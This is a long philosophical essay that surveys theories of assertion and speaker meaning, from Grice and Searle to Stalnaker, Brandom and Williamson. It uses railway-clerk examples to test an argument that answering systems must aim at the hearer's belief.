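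The American philosopher Wayne Davis draws a different lesson from these cases. In *Speaker meaning*, Davis (1992) connects what speakers mean with expressing something rather than communicating it. According to *Davis' neo-Gricean theory* (Speaks 2008), a set of notes on Davis's later book, he holds roughly that to mean that *p* by an action is to intend the action to indicate that one believes *p* at that moment. One thing indicates another if their relation would give a suitably placed observer a reason to expect the second. A footprint can indicate something even on an empty beach. The speaker therefore doesn't have to intend anything about a hearer's mind, and Speaks agrees that the account seems to handle the solitary speaker, the reminder and the confession. The child can indicate that he believes he broke the window even though his mother needs no indication of it.

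Speaks asks who the suitably placed observer is. If it is someone who knows English, the account of what speakers mean relies on English sentences having meanings, which is part of what the account was supposed to explain. Redefinition V has the same difficulty whenever the property it mentions is knowing English. Speaks also considers someone who feels so misunderstood that he says, in one sentence, that *p* and that he expects nobody to work out that he believes it. He seems to mean both halves. But Davis holds that people expect what they intend, so on Davis's view the speaker can't both mean the first half and be right about the second.

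Another of Speaks's objections also applies to Grice's exhibitive account. A careful clerk says, "I believe the 9:15 is cancelled," to avoid saying that it is. He intends the traveller to think that he believes it is cancelled, and on the exhibitive account that is enough for him to have meant that it is cancelled. This shows only that the account counts speakers as meaning things they don't mean, and it would not undermine the argument about answering systems.

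### Defending the belief aim

Some philosophers still defend the simple view that asserting *p* means openly intending the hearer to believe it. *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies* (Harris 2020) defends it against Andreas Stokke's argument from lies that nobody could believe. In one example, a dean knows that a student cheated, and the student knows that the dean knows. Everyone is also aware that the dean never punishes a student who doesn't confess, so the student says, "I didn't cheat." Stokke argues that the student is lying and that to lie is to assert something one does not believe. He concludes that one can assert something without intending the hearer to believe it.

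Harris thinks such cases are of several kinds, and that none of them is an assertion made without aiming at the hearer's belief. In some, the liar is irrational. A child who says he didn't hit his sister, when his parents have just watched him do it, may be trying to deceive them even though he knows he can't. Stokke holds that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible, but Harris thinks this is possible but irrational, as when someone orders a broken-down car to start.

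Other liars only pretend to assert something, in order to convey something else. In Harris's example, Bob has agreed to mow the lawn at two o'clock. At five past two, Ann finds him playing a video game and asks what time it is. Bob says, "Oh, it's about 1:45." Both of them know that it isn't, and he means that he won't mow the lawn yet.

In the remaining cases, Harris says, the speaker is making a move in an institution. He uses Jessica Keiser's example of Frank Pentangeli, a witness in *The Godfather: Part II* who has sworn in an affidavit that Michael Corleone runs a crime syndicate. At the Senate hearing, Pentangeli sees his brother sitting with the Corleones and retracts his statement in a tone that convinces nobody. Harris argues that testifying is not a kind of asserting. A witness who had already told the same people everything on the courthouse steps would still have a reason to testify,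 because the purpose of testimony is to put something on the record. He thinks the cheating student may be doing much the same thing less formally, by saying the words that the dean's policy requires.

Harris does not call the awkward cases assertions, which may seem like a way of saving his theory. He replies that "assertion" is a technical term, that ordinary speakers hardly use it, and that a theory of communication should draw its categories where they explain most. That is a reasonable way to define a term, and it works well for Pentangeli, but his three categories are for liars and fit sincere speakers less well. Someone who tells his neighbours every year that he did not start the fire, knowing they will never believe him, need not be irrational, and there may be no institution in which his words count for anything. He might be hinting at something else, such as that he won't be driven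 out of the village, but he might just want to have said it. Neale reports John Searle's similar point that people sometimes feel a duty to speak up and don't care whether anyone believes them.

Harris's defence also creates a problem for anyone who uses it in the argument about answering systems. Pentangeli is answering a senator's questions. If he does so without asserting anything, then people can answer questions without telling the questioner anything, and premise (1), which says that answering is telling, is false. The exam candidate is also a counterexample to one of the argument's premises. If her answer tells the examiner that Waterloo took place in 1815, the false premise is one of those about telling and meaning. If it doesn't, because telling people things involves trying to inform them, the false premise is (1).

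Neale's own solution is to leave the aim of producing belief out of the analysis, though speakers often have it. He suggests that the speaker need only openly intend the hearer to actively entertain the thought that *p*, or the thought that the speaker believes *p*. The candidate, the friend at the dinner table and the stonewaller can all have this intention. But so can someone who says "Suppose the 9:15 is cancelled", which openly gets the traveller to think about a cancellation without claiming that there is one. Neale's condition therefore doesn't distinguish asserting something from merely raising it.

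### Premise (3) after the repairs

With Grice's exhibitive repair, premise (3) becomes the claim that to mean that *p* is to intend the hearer to think that the speaker thinks that *p*. It then follows only that every answering system aims to get its asker to believe that the system takes its answer to be true. At the station, such a system would still have a reason to sound sure of itself, but no reason to invent a signal failure. Its goal would be satisfied as well by a traveller who thought the screen was sincere but mistaken as by one who believed it and went to look for a bus.

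The solitary speaker is a counterexample even to the repaired premise, unless Redefinition V succeeds. A defender could restrict the premise to utterances addressed to somebody without weakening the argument, since premise (2) is only about speaking to a hearer. This restriction doesn't help with the stonewaller, because he is a suspect answering detectives, and he doesn't expect them to believe his answer or to believe that he believes it.

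## Aiming only to be understood, to give evidence or to add to the common ground

The stonewalling suspect presumably still wants the detectives to understand what he is saying, and would repeat himself if they misheard. Several philosophers have concluded that speakers do have open intentions, as Grice thought, but with a different aim from the one he proposed.

### Being understood

The American philosopher John Searle came to this view gradually. In *What is a speech act?* (1965), he still agreed with Grice that people who make assertions are characteristically trying to convince somebody.

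Searle objected in 1965 that Grice had left out the rules of language. In his example, an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War wants them to believe that he is a German officer. He recites the only line of German he knows, which is from a poem and means "Knowest thou the land where the lemon trees bloom?" He hopes they will think he is telling them that he is a German officer. The soldier seems to have all the intentions that Grice required, but Searle thought it plainly false that he *means* that he is a German officer.

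By the time of *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle no longer thought that an assertion had to aim at convincing anyone. As Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, report the argument, a hearer can recognise that he is supposed to believe something and refuse to believe it. The speaker has still made the statement. Searle concluded that belief is a perlocutionary effect, which a speaker may or may not be after, and that the effect every speaker aims at is the hearer's understanding. He called this the illocutionary effect. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who utters a sentence and means it literally intends

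(a) the utterance to make the hearer aware that a certain state of affairs, specified by the rules for the sentence, obtains;

(b) the hearer to become aware of this by recognising intention (a);

(c) the hearer to recognise intention (a) by knowing those rules.

When the clerk says that the 9:15 is cancelled, the state of affairs in (a) is that the clerk has vouched for the cancellation, not the cancellation itself, because under Searle's rule for assertion the words count as an undertaking that this is how things are. The traveller can know that the clerk has vouched for the cancellation without believing that the train is cancelled.

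An intention to be understood is unusual in that recognising it is enough to fulfil it. If the traveller answers, "I don't believe you," his reply shows that he understood the clerk, even though he wasn't convinced. The account also fits the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an employee who reads out departures over a station loudspeaker because it is her job and doesn't care whether any passenger believes her. She would probably still repeat an announcement drowned out by a passing train, which suggests that she intends to be understood. If premise (3) said only that to mean something is to intend to be understood, the argument would show only that answering systems aim at being understood. That aim would give the information point a reason to use short words and large type, but no reason to invent a signal failure.

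Aiming at understanding doesn't set assertion apart from other illocutionary acts, since people who ask questions or give warnings want to be understood too. Searle uses the rule to distinguish assertion from these other acts. Bennett (1991) points out in *How do Gestures Succeed?* that explaining meaning as the intention to be understood is circular if understanding an utterance is knowing what it means. The rule helps here as well, because Searle can say that understanding an assertion is knowing what the speaker has undertaken. But then his account doesn't cover Grice's example of the drawing of Mr Y and Mrs X, since no rule specifies what a person undertakes by handing over a sketch.

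In 1986 Searle gave a harder case of speaking out of duty, in which I know that my hearer isn't even paying attention. I don't expect him to understand me, and my speech act is defective, yet I surely mean what I say. Searle now separated meaning something from communicating it. On his account, to mean that *p* is to produce an utterance intending it to represent the state of affairs that *p*. To communicate is to intend, in addition, that somebody recognise this. Bennett finds the proposal neat, but doubts that anyone can say what it is to intend a noise to represent something without appealing to meaning or communication.

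Bennett himself gives up looking for one definition that covers every case. His example is the comic-strip character Andy Capp, who sees that a bar is empty except for a dozing barman, shouts "Drinks all round!" and tells the reader that he has always wanted to say that. Capp means something by his words, but he isn't trying to affect anybody. Bennett suggests starting with simple exchanges, before there is any language, in which people mean things only by trying to produce beliefs or actions in others. Conventions grow out of these exchanges, and a person can then mean something just by choosing a sentence for its conventional meaning, as Capp does.

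This makes the belief aim central to how meaning arises, which may well be right. But it doesn't support premise (3), which has to hold for each answer, because the clerk and the information point both use a language that already exists.

### Giving the hearer evidence

Bach and Harnish agree with Searle that recognising a communicative intention is enough to fulfil it, but they differ from him about what the hearer recognises. On their view, to communicate is to express an attitude such as a belief, a desire or an intention. A speaker expresses an attitude by intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has it, and to recognise this intention. People can therefore express attitudes they don't have. A liar, for example, gives the hearer a reason to think that he believes what he says.

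Bach and Harnish also sort illocutionary acts by the attitudes they express, and they give answers a category of their own, which they call responsives. In answering that the 9:15 is cancelled, the clerk expresses

(i) the belief that it is cancelled, which is what the traveller asked about;

(ii) the intention that the traveller believe it too.

The answer succeeds as communication if the traveller recognises that the clerk is expressing these two attitudes. He needn't believe that the clerk really has them or that the train is cancelled.

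This is weaker than Grice's exhibitive repair, on which the speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes *p*. A reason can be weak or outweighed by other evidence. The detectives might count the suspect's tenth denial as a slight reason to think he believes he was at home, and still conclude from the film that he knows he wasn't. But the account needs them to give the denial some weight. If Joan of Arc knows that her accusers treat everything she says as worthless, it is hard to see how she could intend her words to give them a reason to think anything about her beliefs.

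Clause (ii) brings the belief aim back, though only as something expressed. It fits badly with hearers who won't be persuaded, so the account is adjusted for them: a speaker who knows that his hearer disbelieves *p* and won't change his mind expresses at most a *wish* that the hearer believe it. For hearers who already agree, the account distinguishes asserting from informing. Someone who merely asserts that *p* expresses the intention that the hearer form the belief or continue to hold it, whereas someone who informs a hearer that *p* expresses the intention that the hearer form it. On this account, the exam candidate expresses the intention that her examiner go on believing that Waterloo was fought in 1815. That is a strange intention to express, since there is no risk that the examiner will stop believing it.

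The clause also implies, oddly, that a clerk who believes the train is cancelled but doesn't care whether travellers believe him would express an intention he lacks when he tells them so. Every answer he gave would then be partly insincere, even though he says only what he thinks. The same would be true of a machine designed to answer without aiming at the hearer's belief.

One can test the two clauses separately with a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to G. E. Moore. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, but it is absurd to say. That is easy to explain if asserting something expresses a belief in it, because the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half expressed. If asserting also expressed an intention that the hearer share the belief, we would expect "The 9:15 is cancelled, but I don't mind whether you believe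 me" to be absurd in the same way, but it is only rude. This suggests that an account of assertion should include clause (i) but not clause (ii).

Without clause (ii), Bach and Harnish's account provides very little support for the argument. Even with it, the argument fails at premise (4), which is about whatever *intends* a belief. A speaker who expresses an intention only gives the hearer some reason to think the speaker has that intention.

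### Adding to the common ground

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes assertion by what it does to a conversation. The things that people in a conversation take for granted make up their common ground. Stalnaker represents it by the context set, which is the set of possible situations in which all those things are true. Suppose the clerk and the traveller take it for granted that the buses are running and that the 9:15 train is on time, late or cancelled. The buses run in every situation in the context set, and the train is on time in some, late in others and cancelled in the rest. When the clerk says that the train is cancelled, he proposes to discard the situations in which it is on time or late. If the traveller goes along with this, they can talk about buses without allowing for the chance that the train will turn up.

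In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some reason and ignoring, at least for now, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason to accept a proposition is that one believes it, but people also presume a defendant innocent for the sake of fairness, or make assumptions to plan for a contingency. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

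Stalnaker illustrates the gap between acceptance and belief with a cocktail party. Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but Alice mentions the drink only to identify the man, so Bob doesn't correct her. It becomes common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob doesn't believe it. Alice might not believe it either. They might both know that it is false and that they are both pretending.

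Alice takes it for granted that there is a martini and doesn't assert it, but a hearer can also take for granted what a speaker asserts. A traveller who suspects that the clerk's screen is broken might say, "All right, let's say it's cancelled. Which bus do I want?" He has accepted the clerk's proposal without believing that the train is cancelled, and the conversation can continue.

The model can also account for several speakers who were problems for Grice's account. Under Stalnaker's rules, an asserted proposition should be true in some but not all of the situations in the context set, because asserting what the parties already take for granted is trying to do something already done. The examiner knows when Waterloo was fought, but by asking the question she treats the date as open, so the candidate has something to add. The suspect can propose what he knows the detectives will reject,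 just as a politician can propose a motion that is certain to be defeated.

Belief still matters in Stalnaker's account. He says that in a simple exchange of information, people speak to get others to know things they didn't know before, and he models common ground on common belief. A clerk who answers a traveller's question about a train is taking part in such an exchange, so he usually wants to be believed. But his remark is a proposal because he puts it forward for acceptance.

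The problem, as with Neale's condition, is that someone who says "Suppose the 9:15 is cancelled" also proposes that hearers accept that it is cancelled, and someone who conjectures that it is cancelled may do the same. Stalnaker acknowledged that assuming and conjecturing share this role with assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he has not offered an account of assertion itself. Jonathan Schaffer, Max Kölbel and Andreas Stokke are among the philosophers who have tried to add what is missing.

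The clerk may differ from someone who is only supposing because he proposes that the traveller accept the cancellation *by believing it*, but then assertion again aims at the hearer's belief. He may instead differ because he vouches for the cancellation. In that case vouching makes his remark an assertion, and adding to the common ground is only what usually follows. The second option looks better to me only if the suspect is asserting something, and the examples so far give good reason to think that he is.

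### Showing a commitment openly

A proposal needs somebody to consider it, so Stalnaker's model explains little about the departure board in the empty concourse or the nephew talking to his uncle's portrait. Green's account should cover both cases. Green agrees with Grice that people who mean something act openly, but denies that acting openly requires them to intend an effect on anyone else.

Green uses jaywalking to illustrate overt action. People can jaywalk without realising it, or do it on purpose. They can also do it flagrantly, perhaps adding a sashay to their stride so that anyone watching can see it is deliberate. The flagrant jaywalker's action is overt, which for Green means that it is intentional and that the person intends this to be manifest. Something can be manifest even if nobody notices it, since the bystanders may all be distracted or drunk. On this account, to mean something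 is to show overtly either a psychological state or a commitment, which is a responsibility taken on by speaking.

The commitments let Green distinguish acts that Stalnaker's model treats alike. A clerk who asserts that the train is cancelled is wrong if it isn't, is insincere if he doesn't believe it, and must give the traveller strong reasons if challenged. If he only conjectures that it is cancelled, he can still be wrong, but he needs only some reason to think it true and can give a weaker justification if challenged. If he merely supposes that it is cancelled, he isn't wrong if the train arrives.

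The clerk at the information point can openly commit himself to the claim that the train is cancelled, whatever he hopes the traveller will believe. Joan can commit herself in front of accusers who think she is a fraud. On this account premise (3) is false, and the account does not replace it with another claim about the hearer's mind.

But it isn't obvious what it means for an action to be overt when nobody is there. The flagrant jaywalker sashays for the benefit of possible onlookers. He might cross a street he knows to be deserted in the same way, but it would be odd to call him flagrant then. Green can reply that an action may be available to observers even if there aren't any, as a mountain may be visible from a valley where nobody lives. That explains how the action can be manifest, but the definition also requires that the person *intend* it to be manifest, which the reply doesn't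 show. The nephew raised the same difficulty for Grice's Redefinition V, since he may never have thought about eavesdroppers.

A diarist who writes in a cipher is an even harder case. Anyone who found the diary could see that she wrote in it deliberately, but she chose a cipher so that nobody could tell which beliefs or commitments it records. She still seems to mean what she writes, even if she never intends to reread it.

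These cases count against overtness as an account of everything people mean, but much less against it as an account of answers, because someone who answers a question has a questioner to be open with. The accounts differ as follows in what they say an asserting speaker aims at.

| Account | Target | Is the hearer's belief in *p* required as an aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle (1969) | The hearer's understanding of what the speaker has undertaken | No |
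| Bach and Harnish | The hearer's taking the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker believes *p* and intends the hearer to believe it | No, but the speaker expresses an intention to produce it |
| Stalnaker | Acceptance of *p* for the purposes of the conversation | No, though it is the usual purpose of a simple exchange of information |
| Green | No effect on a hearer; the speaker openly shows a commitment to *p* | No |

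## Assertion as undertaking a commitment

Someone who says "Bill will close the window" might be asserting that he will, asking him to do it, or practising English pronunciation. MacFarlane (2011), in *What Is Assertion*, uses this example to ask what makes an utterance an assertion. Green's answer was that the speaker openly shows a commitment. Other philosophers think the commitment is all or most of what matters, so that to assert that *p* is to commit oneself to *p*. On this view, someone who asserts that Bill will close the window has to answer for it if he doesn't, unlike someone practising pronunciation.

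On this view, a clerk who tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled asserts this by taking on a responsibility, whatever he wants the traveller to believe. Philosophers have used the word "commitment" for two different responsibilities.

### Answering for a claim and defending it

Peirce explained assertion through an especially formal kind, the affidavit. Someone who swears before a magistrate that something is true will suffer for it if it turns out to be false. Peirce thought people who assert things in ordinary conversation run the same kind of risk, with less at stake. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, quotes him as saying that someone who asserts a falsehood "forfeits in a measure his reputation for veracity". Peirce thought that if nothing is at risk, there is no real assertion. His example of a remark that isn't a real assertion, which Boyd (2016) cites in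 *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility*, was "I am perfectly delighted to see you". Nobody gives this remark much weight or punishes people for saying it when it isn't true.

William Alston similarly held that speakers take responsibility for *p* when they knowingly open themselves to blame if *p* is false. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), calls this accountability. It depends on whether other people would be entitled to blame the speaker, so a prank caller who lies from an isolated phone box is accountable even if nobody finds out who called. Having an excuse doesn't remove accountability either. We wouldn't blame someone in the Middle Ages for saying that the Sun goes round the Earth, but they would need an excuse only because they were accountable for the claim.

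The other responsibility, which Marsili calls discursive, concerns what speakers must do as the conversation goes on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Hamblin pointed out that people who have asserted something shouldn't then flatly contradict it. Robert Brandom holds that an assertion has two effects: it obliges the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and it authorises hearers to claim whatever follows from it. In a formulation that MacFarlane gave in 2003, people who assert something commit themselves, among other things, to

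(a) giving adequate grounds for its truth in response to any appropriate challenge; or

(b) where appropriate, passing this responsibility to another asserter on whose word they are relying.

A speaker can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the assertion. If a traveller doubts a clerk's assertion that the 9:15 is cancelled, the clerk can defend it by turning the monitor round or by saying that the control room told him. If he can do neither, he should take it back.

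These philosophers disagree about what counts as a challenge. For Brandom, a challenger must assert something incompatible with the original claim and appear equally entitled to assert it. Marsili thinks this is too strict and also counts questions such as "How do you know?" and "Is that true?" The broader view fits the station example better, because travellers rarely have a competing claim to make about the train. On either view, some challenges are out of place. For example, it would be wrong to interrupt a eulogy to ask whether the speaker really loved the deceased. Marsili thinks the listeners have a right to ask, but politeness overrides it.

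A speaker can have one of these responsibilities without the other. In one of Marsili's examples, someone at a staff dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If a colleague asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing. But if it turns out that he had asked one of them to stay late at the office and never invited the other, people can rightly blame him for suggesting something false. Conversely, when a debater agrees to argue that it is commendable to eat children, the other side can demand reasons for everything he says, but nobody can blame him if it is false.

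Searle's account of assertion includes both responsibilities. In his terms, the rule that an assertion counts as an undertaking is constitutive, because it defines asserting as the rules of chess define checkmate. He later explained that asserters should be able to give reasons for what they say and that others can hold them responsible if it is false. Another of Searle's rules requires that it not be obvious to both speaker and hearer that the hearer already knows that *p*. The exam candidate breaks this rule with every correct answer. But the rule is only a condition for an assertion to be free of defects, and it concerns what the hearer knows beforehand, not what the speaker wants him to believe afterwards.

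Bart Geurts extends the idea from assertion to communication in general. For Geurts, a commitment is a relation between a speaker, a hearer and a proposition, and it requires the speaker to act in keeping with the proposition. So a clerk who tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled and then sells him a ticket for it has broken a commitment, even if he says nothing during the sale. Harris (2019), who replies to Geurts from the opposing side in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, calls his view "admirably clear and resolute".

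### Keeping score at the station

Brandom thinks of these responsibilities as entries on a scoreboard. He took the idea of a conversational score from David Lewis, as Cull (2019) explains in *When Alston Met Brandom*. Each move in a conversation changes what the participants have to answer for and what they may go on to say.

Suppose the clerk says the 9:15 is cancelled. The traveller asks how he knows, since the departure board shows the train as on time. The clerk replies that the operator's data feed lists it as cancelled. The traveller then rings a friend who is expecting him and says the train is cancelled. Finally, the control room calls the clerk, and he tells the traveller that he takes it back because the feed was wrong.

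| Move | The clerk's commitments | The traveller's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk asserts that the train is cancelled | Open to blame if it isn't; must defend the claim or retract it if challenged | None, but may repeat the claim on the clerk's authority |
| The traveller challenges the claim | As before, and now owes an answer | Answerable for saying that the board shows the train as on time |
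| The clerk defends the claim | Answerable for the cancellation and for what the feed lists | As before |
| The traveller tells the friend that the train is cancelled | As before, and the traveller may refer the friend to him for reasons | Answerable for the board and, to the friend, for the cancellation |
| The clerk retracts the claim | Answerable for what the feed lists and for its being wrong, but no longer for the cancellation | As before, but can no longer defend the cancellation by citing the clerk |

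The last row shows why commitment theorists attach such importance to retraction. The clerk can't undo having said that the train was cancelled. Ball therefore argues, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, that he must be cancelling something that the assertion produced and that lasted until he took it back, and that this is a commitment. Once the clerk has retracted, the traveller ought to ring his friend again. According to Shapiro, people who make claims lightly and withdraw them whenever anyone objects may lose the authority that lets others rely on their word.

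None of the entries records what the traveller believes. They would be the same whether he believed the clerk from the start or thought throughout that the clerk was a fool and rang his friend because he was glad of an excuse not to go. If the clerk had said nothing and the traveller had seen a notice of the cancellation on the board, the traveller would have formed the belief without the clerk taking on any commitment.

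The table would also accommodate most of the speakers who caused trouble for Grice. The candidate who says that Waterloo was fought in 1815 will lose marks if she is wrong, and the examiner can ask her to justify her answer. The detectives can hold the stonewalling suspect to his tenth denial just as they could hold him to his first. The careful clerk who says only "I believe the 9:15 is cancelled" commits himself to less than if he had said that it is cancelled, which is presumably why he puts it that way.

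Solitary speakers are harder to place on a scoreboard. Peirce held that an asserter always supposes that there is or will be an interpreter, but he allowed that this might be a stranger on another planet an aeon later, or the asserter himself a second later. A diarist who burns her page could then be answerable to her later self. But it is unclear what she could demand of herself, or why she should have to answer for what she writes in a diary. This is at most an objection to the account as a general account of assertion. It does not affect the argument about answering systems, which concerns people who have asked something.

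Ball objects to two parts of Brandom's account: the speaker's duty to give reasons and the hearer's licence to repeat the claim. Against the first, if I say that there is a goldfinch in the yard and you challenge me, I can say that I see it. If you challenge that too, I may have nothing further to offer, yet I needn't take anything back. Against the second, Ball thinks that if the clerk was lying, the traveller was not entitled to tell his friend that the train was cancelled. At best he has an excuse, and only people who have done something wrong need one. Brandom can answer that seeing something is a way of being entitled to say it, and that the hearer's licence lapses if the speaker wasn't entitled to the claim. Both objections are about what the speaker owes and what the hearer may say, and accepting them wouldn't add the hearer's belief to the account.

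A further question is whether the information point could have a column in such a table or the railway would have to answer for it.

### Peirce's effort to convince

Peirce, who first proposed the commitment account, also held that assertion aims at belief. He thought that every assertion involves an effort to convince, and he used that effort to explain why speakers take responsibility for what they say. In the passage that Boyd quotes, he argues that speakers who want to convince a hearer have to supply a reason for believing them. The hearer would have no such reason if speakers could lie without consequences, so speakers must put their standing at risk. On this account, the clerk opens himself to blame in order to be believed.

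Shapiro dates this passage to 1908. Peirce was less definite in a 1903 lecture, where he compared asserting with betting. Both expose a person to a loss if a certain proposition is false. But the bettor hopes that the other man will stake something on the opposite, while the asserter "always (or almost always)" wants the other man to be led to do as he does. The qualification in brackets allows for exceptions such as the exam candidate and Joan of Arc.

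Peirce needed the speaker's wish, or something like it, to distinguish assertions from bets. If accepting a liability were enough for asserting, betting that the train will be late would be asserting that it will. Shapiro suggests another way to exclude bets. Signing a piece of paper counts as swearing an affidavit only because there is an institution of affidavits. Assertion may be an institution too, and its function may be to help people communicate truths by letting speakers accept liability for what they say. Betting does not have that function. On this proposal, a speaker may still need an intention, but only an openly expressed intention to perform an act of the right kind.

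A critic could say that belief still explains why the institution of assertion exists. Speakers accept liability so that hearers can rely on them, and relying on the clerk's word that the train is cancelled normally means believing it. This would not surprise Green, who thinks that types of speech act develop as institutions that help people achieve social aims, such as acquiring and transmitting information. It is hard to see how the practice of assertion could have survived if nobody ever believed what was asserted.

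However, a practice can have a purpose that people don't intend each time they take part in it. Railways employ ticket inspectors to discourage people from travelling without paying. An inspector who checks the season ticket of a passenger he has known for twenty years isn't trying to discourage her from anything, but he has still inspected her ticket. Similarly, when a clerk tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled, he can make himself answerable for that claim because she asked and answering is his job. *Social Character*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, warns against a related inference. Theorists find that communication essentially has a certain feature and infer that anyone who intends to communicate must intend that feature. The supplement suggests that this may be a fallacy, because being able to tell communicating from other things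 seems to be enough for intending to communicate.

This reply works against premise (3), which is about what each speaker intends. It leaves open whether an assertion could aim at the hearer's belief by having the function of producing it.

The critic's claim that reliance involves belief is also not quite right. Suppose the railway pays for a taxi whenever its staff wrongly tell someone that a train is cancelled. A traveller who suspects that the clerk is mistaken can still rely on what he said and take a taxi, because the railway will have to pay if the train runs. The traveller relies on the clerk's commitment without believing him. This fits well with Geurts's view that the purpose of commitments is to let people coordinate their actions. But such arrangements are unusual. Most people who act on the clerk's word believe him, partly because they know he will be in trouble if he is wrong.

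Shapiro makes a similar point without treating the hearer's belief as an aim. People generally wouldn't expose themselves to blame for a claim, or to demands that they justify it, unless they believed it and had good reason to. So an assertion usually gives hearers some reason to think it is true. The commitment account can therefore explain why people tend to believe what they are told, even when the speaker doesn't care whether they do.

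### Committing oneself without asserting

The best-known objection to these accounts comes from Peter Pagin, who argued in 2004 that people can take on the commitment without making the assertion. In his example, a speaker begins "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition" and completes the sentence with the claim that black swans exist. Someone who says this seriously has taken on the commitment, but doesn't seem to have asserted that there are black swans. What he says would be accurate even if there were none. If the clerk told the traveller, "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the 9:15 is cancelled," the traveller might well still ask whether the train is cancelled.

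Pagin's method works on other definitions too. If a theory defines assertion by its social effects, we can imagine a speaker who simply declares that he is producing those effects. Pagin's example against Brandom is a speaker who authorises the hearer to claim that *p* and undertakes responsibility for justifying it.

MacFarlane makes a similar point with an example in less peculiar language. A defence lawyer signs a contract that commits her to vindicating her client's innocence when challenged. At home she tells her family that he is guilty. She doesn't seem to have contradicted herself, which suggests that she didn't assert his innocence by signing. According to Shapiro, MacFarlane suggests that signing lacks Brandom's second effect, the authority given to others. Nobody who reads the contract is entitled to claim that the client is innocent on the lawyer's authority.

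In reply to Pagin, MacFarlane distinguishes what speakers say from what they assert. A speaker who utters the sentence about black swans says something about her commitments, but she may still assert that there are black swans. Similarly, a man who says "I swear that I did not eat the Nutella" is describing what he is doing, but we would naturally report him as claiming that he didn't eat it, and he is lying if he did. I suspect, though, that many people would still hear a difference between this man and Pagin's speaker.

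Philip Pegan replies by amending the theory. We might require anyone who asserts that *p* to do so by uttering a sentence that expresses *p*. But Pagin can then give *p* its own sentence, as in "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." Shapiro notes that we could follow Pegan and add that the commitment must not depend on the sentence's being part of a longer utterance. In Pagin's example it does, because the speaker is committed to the second sentence only by the first. This addition excludes the example but does not explain why the speaker has not asserted that Socrates never existed.

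Shapiro's defence of Brandom offers an explanation. People may be able to take on a duty to defend a claim by announcing that they do, but they can't always give others a licence in the same way. Suppose a spokesperson signs a contract to defend the falsity of a rumour, and the contract adds that readers who want to deny the rumour may cite the contract as their justification. A reader asked for reasons probably couldn't meet the demand by producing the contract. On Brandom's view, an assertion licenses hearers to repeat the claim, but it doesn't follow that announcing the licence would have the same effect.

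Marsili and Green (2021), in *Assertion: A (partly) social speech act*, argue that Pagin's test is unreliable because it produces too many counterexamples. But they agree with him that social effects are not enough to define assertion, because someone who asserts a proposition also presents it as true. Marsili builds this into his definition of 2024, on which a speaker asserts that *p* if and only if the speaker

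(i) utters an expression whose content is *p*;

(ii) thereby presents *p* as true;

(iii) thereby becomes both accountable and discursively responsible for *p*.

Condition (i) excludes what speakers take for granted or merely imply. In Cull's example, a major who says "Polish your boots, Private!" is committed to the claim that the private has boots, but he doesn't assert it. Condition (iii) excludes guesses and conjectures. Condition (ii) is meant to exclude Pagin's sentence.

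The phrase "presents as true" needs explaining, because even an out-of-date label on a bottle presents something as true in a sense. Marsili explains that an act presents *p* as true if we would call the act correct only if *p* is true. If someone asserted that there were black swans and we learned that there were none, we would say that the speaker was wrong. If the speaker had instead said "I hereby commit myself…", we might think that was rash, but we wouldn't call it incorrect.

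The dispute continues, and Hansen (2026) takes Pagin's side in *Extending Pagin's Gambit*. But even if Pagin is right that his speaker isn't asserting, a missing intention to convince doesn't explain why. Suppose the clerk says "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the 9:15 is cancelled" because he thinks a solemn formula will convince the traveller. He now has the intention as well as the commitment, but if he wasn't asserting that the train is cancelled before, he still isn't. As the encyclopedia's supplement points out, the same kind of example can be used against accounts based on intentions. The clerk could announce, "I hereby intend you to believe that the 9:15 is cancelled, and to recognise that I do," and the traveller could still ask him whether the train was cancelled.

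## Assertion defined by a norm or by a function

In 1996 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed a definition of assertion that mentions neither the speaker's intentions nor the speaker's commitments. On his view, assertion is the one speech act to which a certain rule applies. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule is

One must: assert *p* only if one knows *p*.

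A clerk who tells a traveller that the 9:15 is cancelled follows this rule if he knows that it is, but breaks it if he is guessing, even if he guesses right.

### One rule for asserting

Most philosophers in this debate take the rule to be constitutive, as Searle took his to be. Traffic laws, by contrast, are not constitutive of driving, because people could drive without them. Williamson thinks an utterance is an assertion because his rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker obeys. A clerk who lies about the train has still made an assertion, because only an assertion can break the rule.

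Assertions are also subject to standards that aren't specific to asserting. It would be rude of the clerk to comment on the traveller's hat, and just as rude to ask about it. *The test of truth* (Turri 2013) makes a similar point about chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally to avoid torture acts sensibly, but this doesn't show that the rules allow the move.

Other philosophers have kept the form of Williamson's rule and changed the condition:

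(a) the truth rule: assert *p* only if *p* is true;

(b) the justification rule: assert *p* only if you have good enough reason to believe it;

(c) the belief rule: assert *p* only if you believe it.

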